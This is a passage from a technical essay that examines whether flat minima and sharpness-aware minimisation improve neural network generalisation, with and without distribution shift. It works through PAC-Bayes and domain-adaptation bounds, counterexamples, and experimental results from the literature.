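The argument for flat minima is more than twenty years older than SAM. It was about generalisation, meaning good predictions on new examples from the training distribution. A shift can reverse the preference for flat minima only if that preference is sound without a shift, and the evidence for it is weaker than the usual advice suggests.

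### Fewer bits, less overfitting

*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) proposed an algorithm that searches for large connected regions of weights in which the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region don't have to be exact, so each can be written with only a few digits. If a weight lies in a range of width R and can vary within an interval of width Δ with little effect on the loss, specifying it takes about log₂(R/Δ) bits. A tenfold increase in Δ saves about 3.3 bits per weight, or 3,300 bits in a network of 1,000 weights.

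A counting argument shows why a short description helps. Suppose we fix the code before seeing any data. At most 2ᵏ models have a description of k bits. A model that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs gets n random training examples right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that any such model fits the training set is therefore at most 2ᵏe^(−εn). If we set this equal to a small number δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every k-bit model that fits the data has an error of at most

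$$\varepsilon = \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 7% for a network of 1,000 bits and at most 30% for one of 4,300 bits. *Flat Minima* (1997), by the same two authors, gives a Bayesian form of the argument, in which flat minima correspond to simple networks with little expected overfitting.

The result depends on the coding scheme. The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues applies to a scheme with a fixed number of decimal places, because such a scheme can give the same function a long or a short description.

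### Noise on the weights

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") make a similar argument with random noise in place of rounding. Choose a distribution P over weights before seeing the data, and a distribution Q after training. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard version of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{test loss}] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{training loss}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

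The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P. If P is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around zero, and Q is the same noise around the trained weights w, the divergence is ‖w‖²/2σ². Suppose ‖w‖² = 100 and there are 60,000 examples. The square-root term in the bound is then about 0.20 with σ = 0.1 and about 0.07 with σ = 0.3. A flat minimum gets the better guarantee because the larger noise raises its training loss only a little, while the same noise would raise the loss more at a sharp minimum.

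But the guarantee covers the average of many noisy networks, not the trained network, and it depends on the size of the weights as well as on flatness. It is also only an upper limit on error, so a sharp minimum with a poor guarantee may still predict well. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) adds that the bounds Foret and colleagues gave for SAM depend on the number of weights and may be too loose to guarantee anything.

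### Large batches and sharp minima

The best-known experimental support for flat minima came from comparing training batch sizes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update on a small random batch of examples, so its gradients are noisy. Larger batches are easier to spread over many processors, but in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016) found that large batches reduced test accuracy by up to 5% and led to much sharper minima. They argued that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins until they settle in a flat one, while large batches produce too little noise for the weights to escape.

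Their own observations suggested another possible cause. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small-batch training had ended further from the starting weights. With 50,000 images, one pass through the data takes 1,000 updates with a batch size of 50, but only 10 with a batch size of 5,000. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments traced the loss of accuracy to the smaller number of updates and eliminated it by adjusting that number. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scaling up the learning rate with the batch size and raising it gradually at the start allowed batches of up to 8,192 images with no loss of accuracy. These results make it doubtful that large batches inevitably lead to solutions that generalise badly, although the correlation between sharpness and error was real.

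### Comparisons across thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 measures that might predict how well a network generalises. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks (the standard design for images), varying the training settings systematically to look for causal relationships and not just correlations. Some measures surprisingly failed, while others looked promising. Schliserman and colleagues, among others, cite the study as evidence for flatness.

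A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), was less encouraging. It examined 24 measures derived from that study in individual experimental settings instead of averaging over them. Each measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some did well in 90% of the settings that used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but none was reliable across both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

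Part of the trouble may be poor measurement. *Position* (2025) argues that many of these measures are fragile. It describes two training schedules that produce the same predictor at every step, although measures sensitive to the size of the weights can grow by orders of magnitude under one of them. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for such symmetries in transformers. They treat adaptive sharpness as a first approximation to a measure that follows curved paths through the space of weights. When they included higher-order terms, the measure correlated strongly with generalisation on both text and images.

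*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, a single-author preprint from 2026, takes the rescaling objection further and argues that flatness can't cause good generalisation. But the rescaling objection doesn't apply to adaptive sharpness. In place of flatness, the preprint proposes a property of the learned function called "weakness", roughly the number of ways of completing the data that are compatible with that function. Across 100 networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, it reports that generalisation had a correlation of +0.374 with weakness and −0.226 with sharpness. The correlation with sharpness is weaker, but it is negative, as supporters of flat minima would expect.

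### A flat network that only memorises

Even if flatter networks usually do better, the flattest network that fits the data might not do well. Wen and colleagues studied this in two-layer networks with a simple task. In their experiments, each input was a list of 30 numbers, each −1 or 1, and the label was the product of the first two. They trained each network on 100 examples, using SAM on one example at a time, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

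| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest interpolators generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Without biases (constants that a network adds to its neurons' inputs), the expected squared error of every flattest interpolator falls roughly in proportion to d/n. SAM also found the right rule with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron by its typical output over the training set. The first-layer weights on the two relevant inputs had norms of about 42, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input. However, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) shows that, for more general functions, the data that flat solutions need can grow exponentially with the number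 of inputs.

A few lines of algebra show what goes wrong when the network has biases. For an interpolator trained with squared error,

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,H = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert \nabla_w f(x_i; w)\rVert^2,$$

so sharpness depends only on how sensitive the outputs at the training examples are to the weights. Suppose that a single hidden neuron is active on an example, with activation h and output weight a. The squared gradient is then a²(‖x‖² + 1) + h², where the 1 comes from the bias. Fitting the label requires ah = ±1, and under this condition the smallest possible value is 2√(‖x‖² + 1), or about 11.1 when d = 30. Having several active neurons can't lower it.

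Two different networks reach this minimum. One has four neurons, each of which responds to one combination of the first two inputs, and it is correct on every input. The other has one neuron per training example, which fires only on that example, so the network outputs zero and is useless on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs. The two are equally flat because the trace doesn't depend on what a network does away from the training examples. The second network needs biases, because a neuron without one responds to about half of all inputs.

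In Wen and colleagues' experiments, SAM found flatter solutions than gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, but SAM's solutions generalised much worse and deteriorated after 4,000 passes through the data. They saw the same failure with a smoother type of neuron, for which they had not proved that flat memorising solutions exist.

Adaptive sharpness does distinguish the two networks. If a neuron fires on only one possible input, with activation h, each of its 30 input weights must be at least h/2 in size and its bias must be −14h or lower. This large bias makes the trace of the rescaled Hessian at least 409 for the memorising network, compared with 8 for the four-neuron one. The example is therefore a counterexample only to plain flatness, but that is the kind SAM seeks.

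The result with layer normalisation, which scales the hidden activations for each input to a fixed length, is more puzzling. Flat memorising solutions exist here too, but SAM found solutions that generalised almost perfectly. It did so even when Wen and colleagues fixed the size of the first layer's weights and biases, so that SAM couldn't reduce sharpness by enlarging them. Something other than flatness must have led SAM to the solutions that generalised.

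### Weights that the training data never test

Schliserman and colleagues found a similar failure in a simpler setting, where the loss is a smooth convex function of the weights. They also defined flatness much more strictly, requiring the training loss to be zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

In their construction, each example is a list of 2ⁿ random bits zᵢ, where n is the number of training examples. The model has one weight wᵢ per bit and one extra weight v. The loss on an example is

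$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\!\Big(0,\; \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_i w_i^2 + v^2} - \rho\Big)^2.$$

The loss on an example depends only on v and the weights whose bits are 1, and it is zero if those weights together have a length of at most ρ. Any particular bit is 0 in all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ bits, so the chance that at least one is 0 throughout the training set is about 63%.

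If such a bit has weight 1 and all the other weights are 0, the training loss is zero and stays zero when the weights move by up to ρ in any direction. But the bit is 1 in half of all new examples, and the loss on each of those is (1 − ρ)²/2. The expected loss on fresh data is therefore (1 − ρ)²/4, or about 0.2 when ρ = 0.1, however large the training set. If instead v = ρ and all the other weights are 0, the training loss is again zero, but raising v by any amount δ increases it by δ²/2, which is as sharp as the smoothness assumption allows. This sharp minimum has zero loss on every possible new example.

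The construction doesn't show that flat minima are always bad. Setting all the weights to 0 gives a minimum that is just as flat as the bad one and has zero loss on fresh data. No one yet knows whether there are problems of this kind in which every flat minimum generalises badly. The construction also needs an enormous number of weights, over a billion for 30 training examples, so we can't infer much from it about how often flat minima generalise badly in practice.

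Algorithms that seek flat minima do not always choose the good ones over the bad ones. Schliserman and colleagues examine gradient descent on the worst loss within a radius r, which SAM approximates. They build a problem in which each step moves the weights by η(r − ρ) at right angles to all earlier steps, where η is the learning rate. After T steps, the weights have moved η(r − ρ)√T towards a bad minimum, and the excess loss on fresh data is of the order of this distance squared. SAM can also end at a bad minimum, and in another example it ends at a sharp minimum although a flat one exists. Ordinary gradient descent generalises optimally in the same setting.

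These failures require a radius r larger than the true flatness radius ρ, and it remains open whether SAM can also fail when r is smaller than ρ. The accompanying upper bound is reassuring for very small r. After n steps with a suitable learning rate and r close enough to ρ, SAM's expected loss on fresh data is at most of order 1/n + r²n, which matches ordinary gradient descent if r is at most about 1/n.

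### More data gives sharper solutions

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) looked for sharp solutions that generalise well in ordinary image classifiers. They trained networks on different fractions of a data set and compared all the networks on the loss surface of one small fraction. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is a minimum of the loss on those 60 examples, although training on them alone would not find it.

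They estimated the volume of a basin by moving the weights in each of 500 random directions until the training loss reached 0.1, and measuring the distances. They scaled each perturbation to the size of the network's weights to limit the effect of rescaling. These estimates are rough because the longest distance dominates the result in a space of many dimensions. But the differences between networks were large, and the trends already appeared with 50 directions.

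The networks trained on the small data set had much larger basins on its loss surface than those trained on more data, but much lower test accuracy. On MNIST, a fully connected network reached 67.5% when trained on 0.1% of the data and 97.7% when trained on all of it. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 23.0% and 75.5%. The basins that training found also shrank steadily as the data set grew. For the MNIST network, the longest distance was proportional to the number of examples to the power −0.18, so ten times as much data reduced it by about a third.

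This refutes the claim that flatter minima always generalise better, but the comparison is unusual. The sharper network generalises better because it was trained on up to 59,940 more digits. Someone with only 60 digits can't obtain it by looking for sharp minima, most of which generalise poorly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples to the training set, the networks also had small basins but generalised poorly. When they kept the data fixed, both SAM and smaller batches led to larger basins and better test accuracy, although SAM's gains were modest.

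The pattern had exceptions on two artificial tasks, a spiral-shaped classification problem and arithmetic modulo 97, where networks trained on the larger data sets sometimes had smaller basins than networks trained on still more data. In modular arithmetic, the basin also shrank throughout a long training run in which test accuracy stayed low for many passes through the data and then rose sharply. The sharper solution came from the same training data, so extra examples can't explain why it was better. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network is simple in another sense, because it uses the cyclic structure of the problem.

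### What SGD minimises

The large-batch explanation depends on the noise in SGD driving it towards flat minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* with a deep linear network, a model that multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn and that they could solve exactly. The labels are a linear function of the input plus noise that the network can't fit.

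For small learning rates η, they start from an existing result that SGD behaves as if it minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_B\lVert\nabla \ell_B(w)\rVert^2,$$

where B is a random batch. Among solutions with the same average loss, SGD therefore prefers those whose batch gradients are smallest. Suppose that output k has independent label noise of variance σₖ². For this linear model, at a minimum,

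$$\text{sharpness} = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f_k\rVert^2, \qquad \text{gradient fluctuation} = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f_k\rVert^2.$$

If the noise is equal across outputs, the two sums are proportional and SGD selects the flattest solution. If it is unequal, SGD makes the noisy outputs less sensitive to the weights and the others more sensitive, which increases the total sharpness. For example, in a two-layer network that should copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, the flattest solution has a sharpness of 8. According to their formula, SGD ends at a sharpness of 18.7 if the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, and at about 146 if it has a hundred times.

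Xu and colleagues also found that unequal label noise led to sharper solutions in non-linear networks, including transformers. In the linear model, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full data set. The theory covers only small learning rates, and they expect large ones might suppress the effect. It also doesn't apply to interpolators, because the gradient on every example is zero once the network fits every label exactly.

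In the linear model, all the minima compute the same function as long as the inputs vary in every direction, so the sharper minimum that SGD reaches predicts exactly as well as the flattest one. The result undermines the idea that SGD generalises well because it tends towards flat minima, but it gives no reason to prefer sharp ones.

For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the sharpness is

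$$T = \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_x + d_y\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(W_1^\top W_1 \Sigma_x\big),$$

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, d_y is the number of outputs and ‖W₂‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of W₂. A covariate shift that changes Σₓ can even change which of two solutions is flatter. In the copying task, let solution A have W₂ = diag(√2, 1) and W₁ = diag(1/√2, 1), and let solution B have the same entries in the opposite order. If the input variances are 4 and 1, A has a sharpness of 21 and B has 24. If the variances are 1 and 4, these numbers swap.

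### The preference that remains

Without a shift, there is some reason to prefer flat minima. When two networks have the same architecture and training data, the flatter one often does somewhat better on fresh data, especially if the measure of sharpness accounts for rescaling of the weights. This is an empirical tendency with known exceptions, and no theorem guarantees it for networks in general. The preference for flat minima is therefore modest even before a shift, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found several cases in which sharper networks had lower error on shifted data.

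## Why might a flat minimum withstand a shift?

The main argument for flat minima under a shift is geometric. If the shift changes the loss surface only slightly, the test surface may look like the training surface moved a little to one side. The weights stay where training left them, so they are no longer at the lowest point of the valley. In a wide valley the loss there is only a little higher, but in a narrow one it can be much higher. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) conjectured that flat minima have a larger advantage on data from a new source than on ordinary test data, because the training and test surfaces then differ more.

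### A displaced loss surface

Let w₀ be a minimum of the training loss L_S, and let w₀ + d be the nearby minimum of the test loss L_T. Suppose the two surfaces have the same shape, apart from the displacement d and a constant C:

$$L_T(w) = L_S(w - d) + C.$$

At the trained weights w₀ the gradient of L_S is zero, so expanding to second order gives

$$L_T(w_0) \approx L_S(w_0) + C + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top H d.$$

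With a single weight and d = 0.1, the last term is ½ × 0.1² × 1 = 0.005 at a minimum with curvature 1. At a sharper minimum with curvature 100, it is 0.5, so the loss rises a hundred times as much.

This comparison assumes that d is the same at both minima. But two minima usually compute different functions, so the same new data can move one further than the other. The direction of the displacement matters too, since moving along a direction of low curvature raises the loss only slightly, even if the curvature is very high in another direction. The constant C may also differ between minima.

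The earlier model that predicts one number for every patient, with labels of 0 for the young and 1 for the old, illustrates both terms. Its best prediction moves from 0.1 to 0.5 when the population changes from 90/10 to 50/50. The displacement is therefore 0.4, and since the curvature of the squared error is 2, it adds ½ × 2 × 0.4² = 0.16 to the loss. The total rise is 0.32, from 0.09 to 0.41. The other 0.16 is C, because the lowest loss a single number can achieve rises from 0.09 on the old population to 0.25 on the new one.

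### What determines the displacement

*GA-SAM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this picture. Its Theorem 1 states that the two surfaces have approximately the same shape near their minima if the shift is small enough. The proof assumes that the Hessian stays almost unchanged and that the loss is strongly convex around both minima, meaning that the curvature is at least some positive number μ in every direction. The paper concludes that SAM prepares a network for a displacement that nobody can observe in advance.

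Theorem 2 gives the displacement itself. Let r(z) = p_T(z)/p_S(z) − 1, the fractional change in how often an example z occurs. Then for a small shift

$$d \approx -H^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[r(z)\,\nabla\ell(w_0; z)\big].$$

At w₀ the gradients of the individual examples average to zero under the training distribution, but under the test distribution they average to the expectation in the formula. This expectation is the slope of the test loss at w₀, and multiplying it by −H⁻¹ gives the step to the bottom of a quadratic valley with that slope and curvature H. In the patient example, r is −0.44 for younger patients and 4 for older ones, and the gradients are 0.2 and −1.8. The expectation is 0.9 × (−0.44) × 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 × (−1.8) ≈ −0.8. Dividing by the curvature of 2 and reversing the sign gives 0.4, as before.

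The theorem weakens the argument it was meant to support. The formula for the displacement d includes H, so d depends on the local geometry, and for a given remaining gradient, d is larger when the minimum is flatter. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the length of d that is inversely proportional to μ.

The remaining gradient usually varies between minima as well. To estimate the combined effect, Zhang and colleagues assume that the Hessian H equals the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over the training examples, a common approximation. If G is the typical gradient per weight, the average curvature is then proportional to G², and the length of the displacement d is proportional to 1/G. They use this result to decide how far their algorithm should perturb each layer. It also implies that ½dᵀHd is proportional to G² × 1/G², which doesn't depend on G, so by this estimate the loss rises by the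 same amount at flat and sharp minima.

If b is the expectation in Theorem 2, the displacement increases the loss by ½bᵀH⁻¹b. Under the same assumption about the Hessian, this increase is at most ½E[r²] whatever the curvature, where E[r²] is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions.

These conditions exclude the networks for which the choice between minima matters most. A large network's interpolators typically form a surface along which the loss has zero curvature, so there is no positive μ and H has no inverse. With squared error, an interpolator also has zero gradient on every training example, so reweighting those examples produces no displacement. Any displacement must come from examples outside the training set, for which the ratio r is undefined if p_S contains only the training examples. The assumption about the Hessian also fails, because the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ is zero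 while the Hessian is not.

Zhang and colleagues checked the theory in simulations. Near its minimum, the test loss looked much like the training loss moved to one side. They also replaced a fraction η of the training data with test data. Over 100 trials, the length of the displacement was roughly proportional to η, as the theory predicts. This supports the formula for small shifts, but the trials didn't compare flat minima with sharp ones.

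One variant of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs a layer less when its gradients are large. It raised accuracy on film reviews from 84.4% to 86.1%, compared with 84.8% for ordinary SAM, and also improved two translation tasks. These were standard benchmarks without a deliberate shift between training and test data. The gains support the algorithm, but they are only indirect evidence that flatness protects against shifted data.

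### A bound with three terms

Another approach is to prove an upper bound on the test loss that holds for large shifts as well. Cha and colleagues wrote *SWAD* to introduce a method that averages the weights from many training steps, and they justified the method with such a bound. They consider I training domains with m examples in total, a target domain T, and a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting of the weights w satisfies

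$$L_T(w) < \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le\gamma} L_S(w+\Delta) \;+\; \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i, T) \;+\; \max_j\sqrt{\frac{v_j\ln(m/v_j) + \ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The first term is the worst training loss within distance γ of the weights. At an interpolator, this equals the worst-case sharpness that SAM is designed to reduce.

The second term measures the shift. Div(D_i, T) is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that D_i and T give to any set of inputs, so the whole term lies between 0 and 1. If only the mix of age groups changes, from 90/10 to 50/50, the term is 0.4. If the training and target domains have no inputs in common, the term is 1. The bound is then true but useless, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. Photographs and sketches come close to this case in pixel space.

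The third term accounts for the risk that the training examples are unrepresentative. The proof covers the space of weights with N small regions. N is about (R/γ)ᵏ, where k is the number of weights and R is the diameter of the space. Each region j has a VC dimension v_j, a standard measure of how flexible a family of models is. A larger γ reduces N but increases the first term.

For a deep network, this last term is very large. Cha and colleagues mention that ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights and that PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, has about 10,000 images. If R is only ten times γ, then ln N is about 53 million. Without the contribution from the VC dimension, the term is √(53,000,000/10,000), or about 73, while the loss can't exceed 1.

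The bound also assumes that the same labelling function applies in every domain, which rules out concept shift. Cha and colleagues note that one could add a term for differences in labelling.

Their second theorem bounds how far the target loss can exceed its lowest achievable value at the weights that minimise the worst nearby training loss. The bound includes the gap between the smallest worst-nearby loss and the smallest ordinary training loss, which is small only if the network has a solution that is both flat and accurate. It also includes the divergence twice, once for the solution found and once for the best possible one, and two terms that depend on sample size.

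### The objection about the divergence

Ramé and colleagues object that the first two terms of the bound do not interact. In the first step of their version of the proof, they bound the target loss of any model, flat or sharp, by its expected loss on the training domains plus half the divergence. In the second step, which does not involve the target, they bound that expected loss by the worst nearby training loss plus the sample-size term. Extra flatness therefore lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is severe or absent.

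Flatness may still help despite this objection, because if a flatter network has a lower loss on the training distribution, some of that advantage may carry over to the target. But the bound doesn't support the conjecture that flatness matters more under a shift. Ramé and colleagues also found that SAM reached about the same flatness as weight averaging but did worse on shifted images, so something besides flatness must explain the difference.

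### Sharpness and changes in the input

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, proved a bound that measures the shift more coarsely. They divide the space of inputs and labels into K cells. A model is robust with constant ε if its loss on any point differs by at most ε from its loss on a training example in the same cell. For n training examples and a loss between 0 and M, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ

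$$L_T \;\le\; L_S + M\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big|\frac{n_i(S)}{n} - \frac{n_i(T)}{n}\Big| + 2\varepsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here n_i(S) and n_i(T) are the numbers of source and target examples in cell i, for samples of equal size. The sum measures only movement between cells. Suppose the training inputs all lie between 0.1 and 0.2 and the test inputs between 0.3 and 0.4, with the same label throughout. The two sets don't overlap, so the divergence term of Cha and colleagues is at its maximum of 1. If one cell covers all inputs from 0 to 1 with that label, the sum is zero, and the shift matters only through ε.

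Larger cells reduce the sum and the sample-size term but increase ε. The sample-size term doesn't depend on the number of weights, which is an advantage over older bounds, but it can still be too large to be useful. In an experiment with artificial data, Zou and colleagues used 500 training examples and K = 1,000, which makes this term about 5M, where M is the largest possible loss.

They then relate ε to sharpness, which they define as κ = ‖w‖² Tr H. The factor ‖w‖² compensates for rescaling, much as adaptive sharpness does. For a given partition, they prove that

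$$\varepsilon \le \frac{s^2}{2}\Big(\big[n' + O(q/m)\big]\,\kappa + \tfrac{4}{3}Ls\Big),$$

where q is the number of inputs, m is the number of hidden neurons and n' is at most n. The distance s limits how far the training example with the highest loss in a cell can be from a point in that cell where the loss is lowest. L limits how quickly the curvature of the loss changes as the input moves within a cell.

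A model with one weight shows why sharpness in the weights is related to sensitivity to the input. Let f(x) = wx with squared error. The loss has curvature 2x² with respect to w and 2w² with respect to x. Multiplying the first by ‖w‖² gives κ = 2w²x², so the curvature with respect to x is κ/x². If all inputs have the same length, a model with small κ also has a loss that changes slowly with the input. The factor ‖w‖² is essential because the plain curvature 2x² doesn't depend on w.

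The general proof covers a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. It also requires a convex loss, inputs of fixed length and smoothness within each cell, and holds only with a certain probability over the random weights. Zou and colleagues derive similar results for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and for a simple two-layer linear classifier. They acknowledge that there is still no unified theorem for general networks.

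This answers part of Ramé and colleagues' objection, although Zou and colleagues don't discuss it. If the shift moves inputs only within cells, the sum is zero and a flatter model has a smaller limit on the damage from the shift. A less sensitive model could also use larger cells for the same ε, which would shrink the sum. But the theorem about κ takes the partition as given, and for a given partition the sum depends only on the data. Flatness therefore doesn't reduce the sum when many examples move to other cells, so the objection still applies to large shifts, at least for the kinds of model the theorem covers.

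### A test with rotated coefficients

Zou and colleagues illustrated their theory with ridge regression. They drew 50 training inputs from a normal distribution and computed the labels with a vector of true coefficients. For the test data, they rotated this vector by an angle α, which they increased past 180°. A larger penalty β gave a lower κ and a lower test loss as the shift grew, and they took this as support for flat minima.

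The experiment is weak evidence for that claim. Rotating the coefficients produces a concept shift, whereas a protective effect of small ε concerns test examples that stay close to training examples. The flatness in question is also unusual. For this model

$$\kappa = \lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(X^\top X/n + \beta I\big),$$

where θ̂ is the fitted coefficient vector and X contains the training inputs. A larger β increases the trace, so by the plain measure the minimum of the penalised loss becomes sharper. κ falls only because the coefficients shrink faster than the trace grows. The curvature of the training loss without the penalty is the same for every β.

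Small coefficients also help under a rotation for the simpler reason that cautious predictions produce smaller errors when the old relation becomes misleading. Suppose the true vector has length 1 and the model's coefficients are c times the original ones. With standard normal inputs, the expected squared error after the true vector rotates by an angle α is 1 + c² − 2c cos α. Without a shift, the exact solution c = 1 has an error of 0 and the shrunken solution c = 0.5 has an error of 0.25. If the true coefficients reverse, the errors are 4 and 2.25, while a model that always predicts zero has an error of only 1.

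The experiments on neural networks are more relevant. Zou and colleagues compared networks from four training methods on MNIST digits rotated by angles unseen in training, and the flatter networks tended to be more accurate. They found the same tendency among 60 ERM networks for each unseen style in PACS and among 18 on Camelyon17, a tissue-image dataset whose test images come from a different hospital. On PACS and Camelyon17, they measured sharpness only in the final layer. The plots compare sharpness only with accuracy on shifted data, so the flatter networks may have been more accurate on unshifted data too.

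### Data augmentation as a route to flatness

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its examples, such as rotated or recoloured pictures, while keeping their labels. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that this leads to flatter minima if the copies of each example have a positive probability density everywhere within some distance of it. An augmentation that always makes large changes doesn't meet this condition.

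The argument starts by replacing changes in the weights with equivalent changes in the input. In the model f(x) = wx with w = 2 and x = 4, raising the weight by 0.1 changes the output from 8 to 8.4, and so does raising the input by 0.2. For a general network, Yoo and Yoon show that an input change can reproduce the effect of any small change in the weights. The input change may have to be larger, by a factor that depends on how sensitive the output is to the weights and to the input. Therefore, if the loss is zero throughout a ball around every training input, it is zero throughout some smaller ball around the weights.

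The flatness theorem shows that the least flat zero-loss solution with augmentation is at least as flat as the least flat zero-loss solution without it. Much of this follows from the fact that augmentation can only remove zero-loss solutions, since a continuous model with zero loss on all nearby copies also has zero loss on the originals. The theorem doesn't establish that the particular network found by training will be flatter with augmentation.

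Yoo and Yoon then insert the result into Cha and colleagues' bound. Copies that cover a wider ball allow a larger radius in the space of weights, which reduces the number of regions in the sample-size term. The divergence between the original training data and the target remains unchanged in the bound, so Ramé and colleagues' objection applies here too.

The experiments use five augmentations. AugMix and PixMix blend several images into the original, RandAugment applies a learned policy of alterations, and DeepAug and StyleAug redraw the picture with another network. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Lower numbers are better in the last three columns.

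| Augmentation | Copies within distance 0.5 | Sharpness (low-pass filter) | Sharpness (PAC-Bayes) | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.37 | 179.9 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 9.93% | 1.87 | 155.7 | 42.6 |
| RandAugment | 3.78% | 1.67 | 151.2 | 46.6 |
| PixMix | 0.12% | 1.40 | 136.1 | 35.1 |
| DeepAug | 0.01% | 2.38 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 3.39 | 135.5 | 70.9 |

The three augmentations with a noticeable share of nearby copies led to flatter networks and lower error on images with added noise, blur and similar damage. The two with almost none led to higher error. DeepAug was one of those two, but on ImageNet it produced many copies that Yoo and Yoon count as nearby, and it had the lowest corruption error of all, 56.7 compared with 69.4 for no augmentation. This reversal for one method is their best evidence that nearby copies matter.

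They also claim that more nearby copies bring larger gains, but the results don't support this. AugMix had about 80 times as many close copies as PixMix on CIFAR-100, but PixMix produced a flatter network and a lower error. On ImageNet, AugMix had as many close copies as DeepAug but reduced the corruption error by only 0.03. The flatness measures are also inconsistent. By the PAC-Bayes measure, DeepAug produced by far the flattest network on CIFAR-100, although its error was worse than with no augmentation.

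The pattern is weaker still for changes of style. On PACS, StyleAug gave the highest accuracy on unseen styles, 83.7% compared with 79.8% without augmentation, even though it produces hardly any nearby copies. This is probably because StyleAug trains the network on varied styles and PACS tests it on new artistic styles. An augmentation that resembles the shift can evidently help without satisfying Yoo and Yoon's condition. On OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, only AugMix helped, and only by 0.3 points. None of these comparisons varies flatness while keeping the training images the same, so they can't separate the effect of flatness from that of more varied images.

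### Comparing two minima by their bounds

If flatness makes an upper bound on the loss low enough to be useful, the bound is a good reason to trust the flat solution. But as with the PAC-Bayes bounds, a sharper solution with a higher bound isn't necessarily worse. Showing that it is would require evidence that its actual loss is higher than the flat solution's bound.

In the earlier example with two features, the only training input is (1, 2), and the interpolator that predicts 2x₁ is flatter than the one that predicts x₂. Suppose 90% of test inputs are still (1, 2) but 10% are (1, 0), and the loss is the squared error, capped at 1. The divergence term in the bound of Cha and colleagues is then 0.1. With γ = 0.1, the worst nearby training loss is about 0.04 for the flatter solution and 0.08 for the sharper one. There is no sampling error, because the training distribution contains only one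 point.

| | Flatter solution, 2x₁ | Sharper solution, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on test loss | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Test loss if the true label is 2x₁ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Test loss if the true label is x₂ | 0.1 | 0 |

Both bounds hold in both cases, and the flatter solution always has the lower bound. But which solution is better depends on the label at (1, 0), which appears in neither the bounds nor the training data.

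## Does a flat loss protect a network when its internal features change?

A network's later layers receive only the features that the earlier layers compute from the input, so a shift in the inputs can do harm only by changing those features. For one class of feature changes, the shift has exactly the same effect as a particular change in the weights, whereas the displaced loss surface was an approximation and the bounds between domains gave only upper limits.

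### Changing the features or changing the weights

Cut a network at one layer and write it as f(x) = g(wφ(x)). Here φ(x) is the list of m features that the earlier layers compute, w is the weight matrix of the chosen layer, and g stands for everything after it. Suppose a shift replaces φ(x) by (I + A)φ(x), where I is the identity matrix and A is some m × m matrix. Then

$$g\big(w(I+A)\phi(x)\big) = g\big(w\phi(x) + wA\phi(x)\big) = g\big((w+wA)\phi(x)\big).$$

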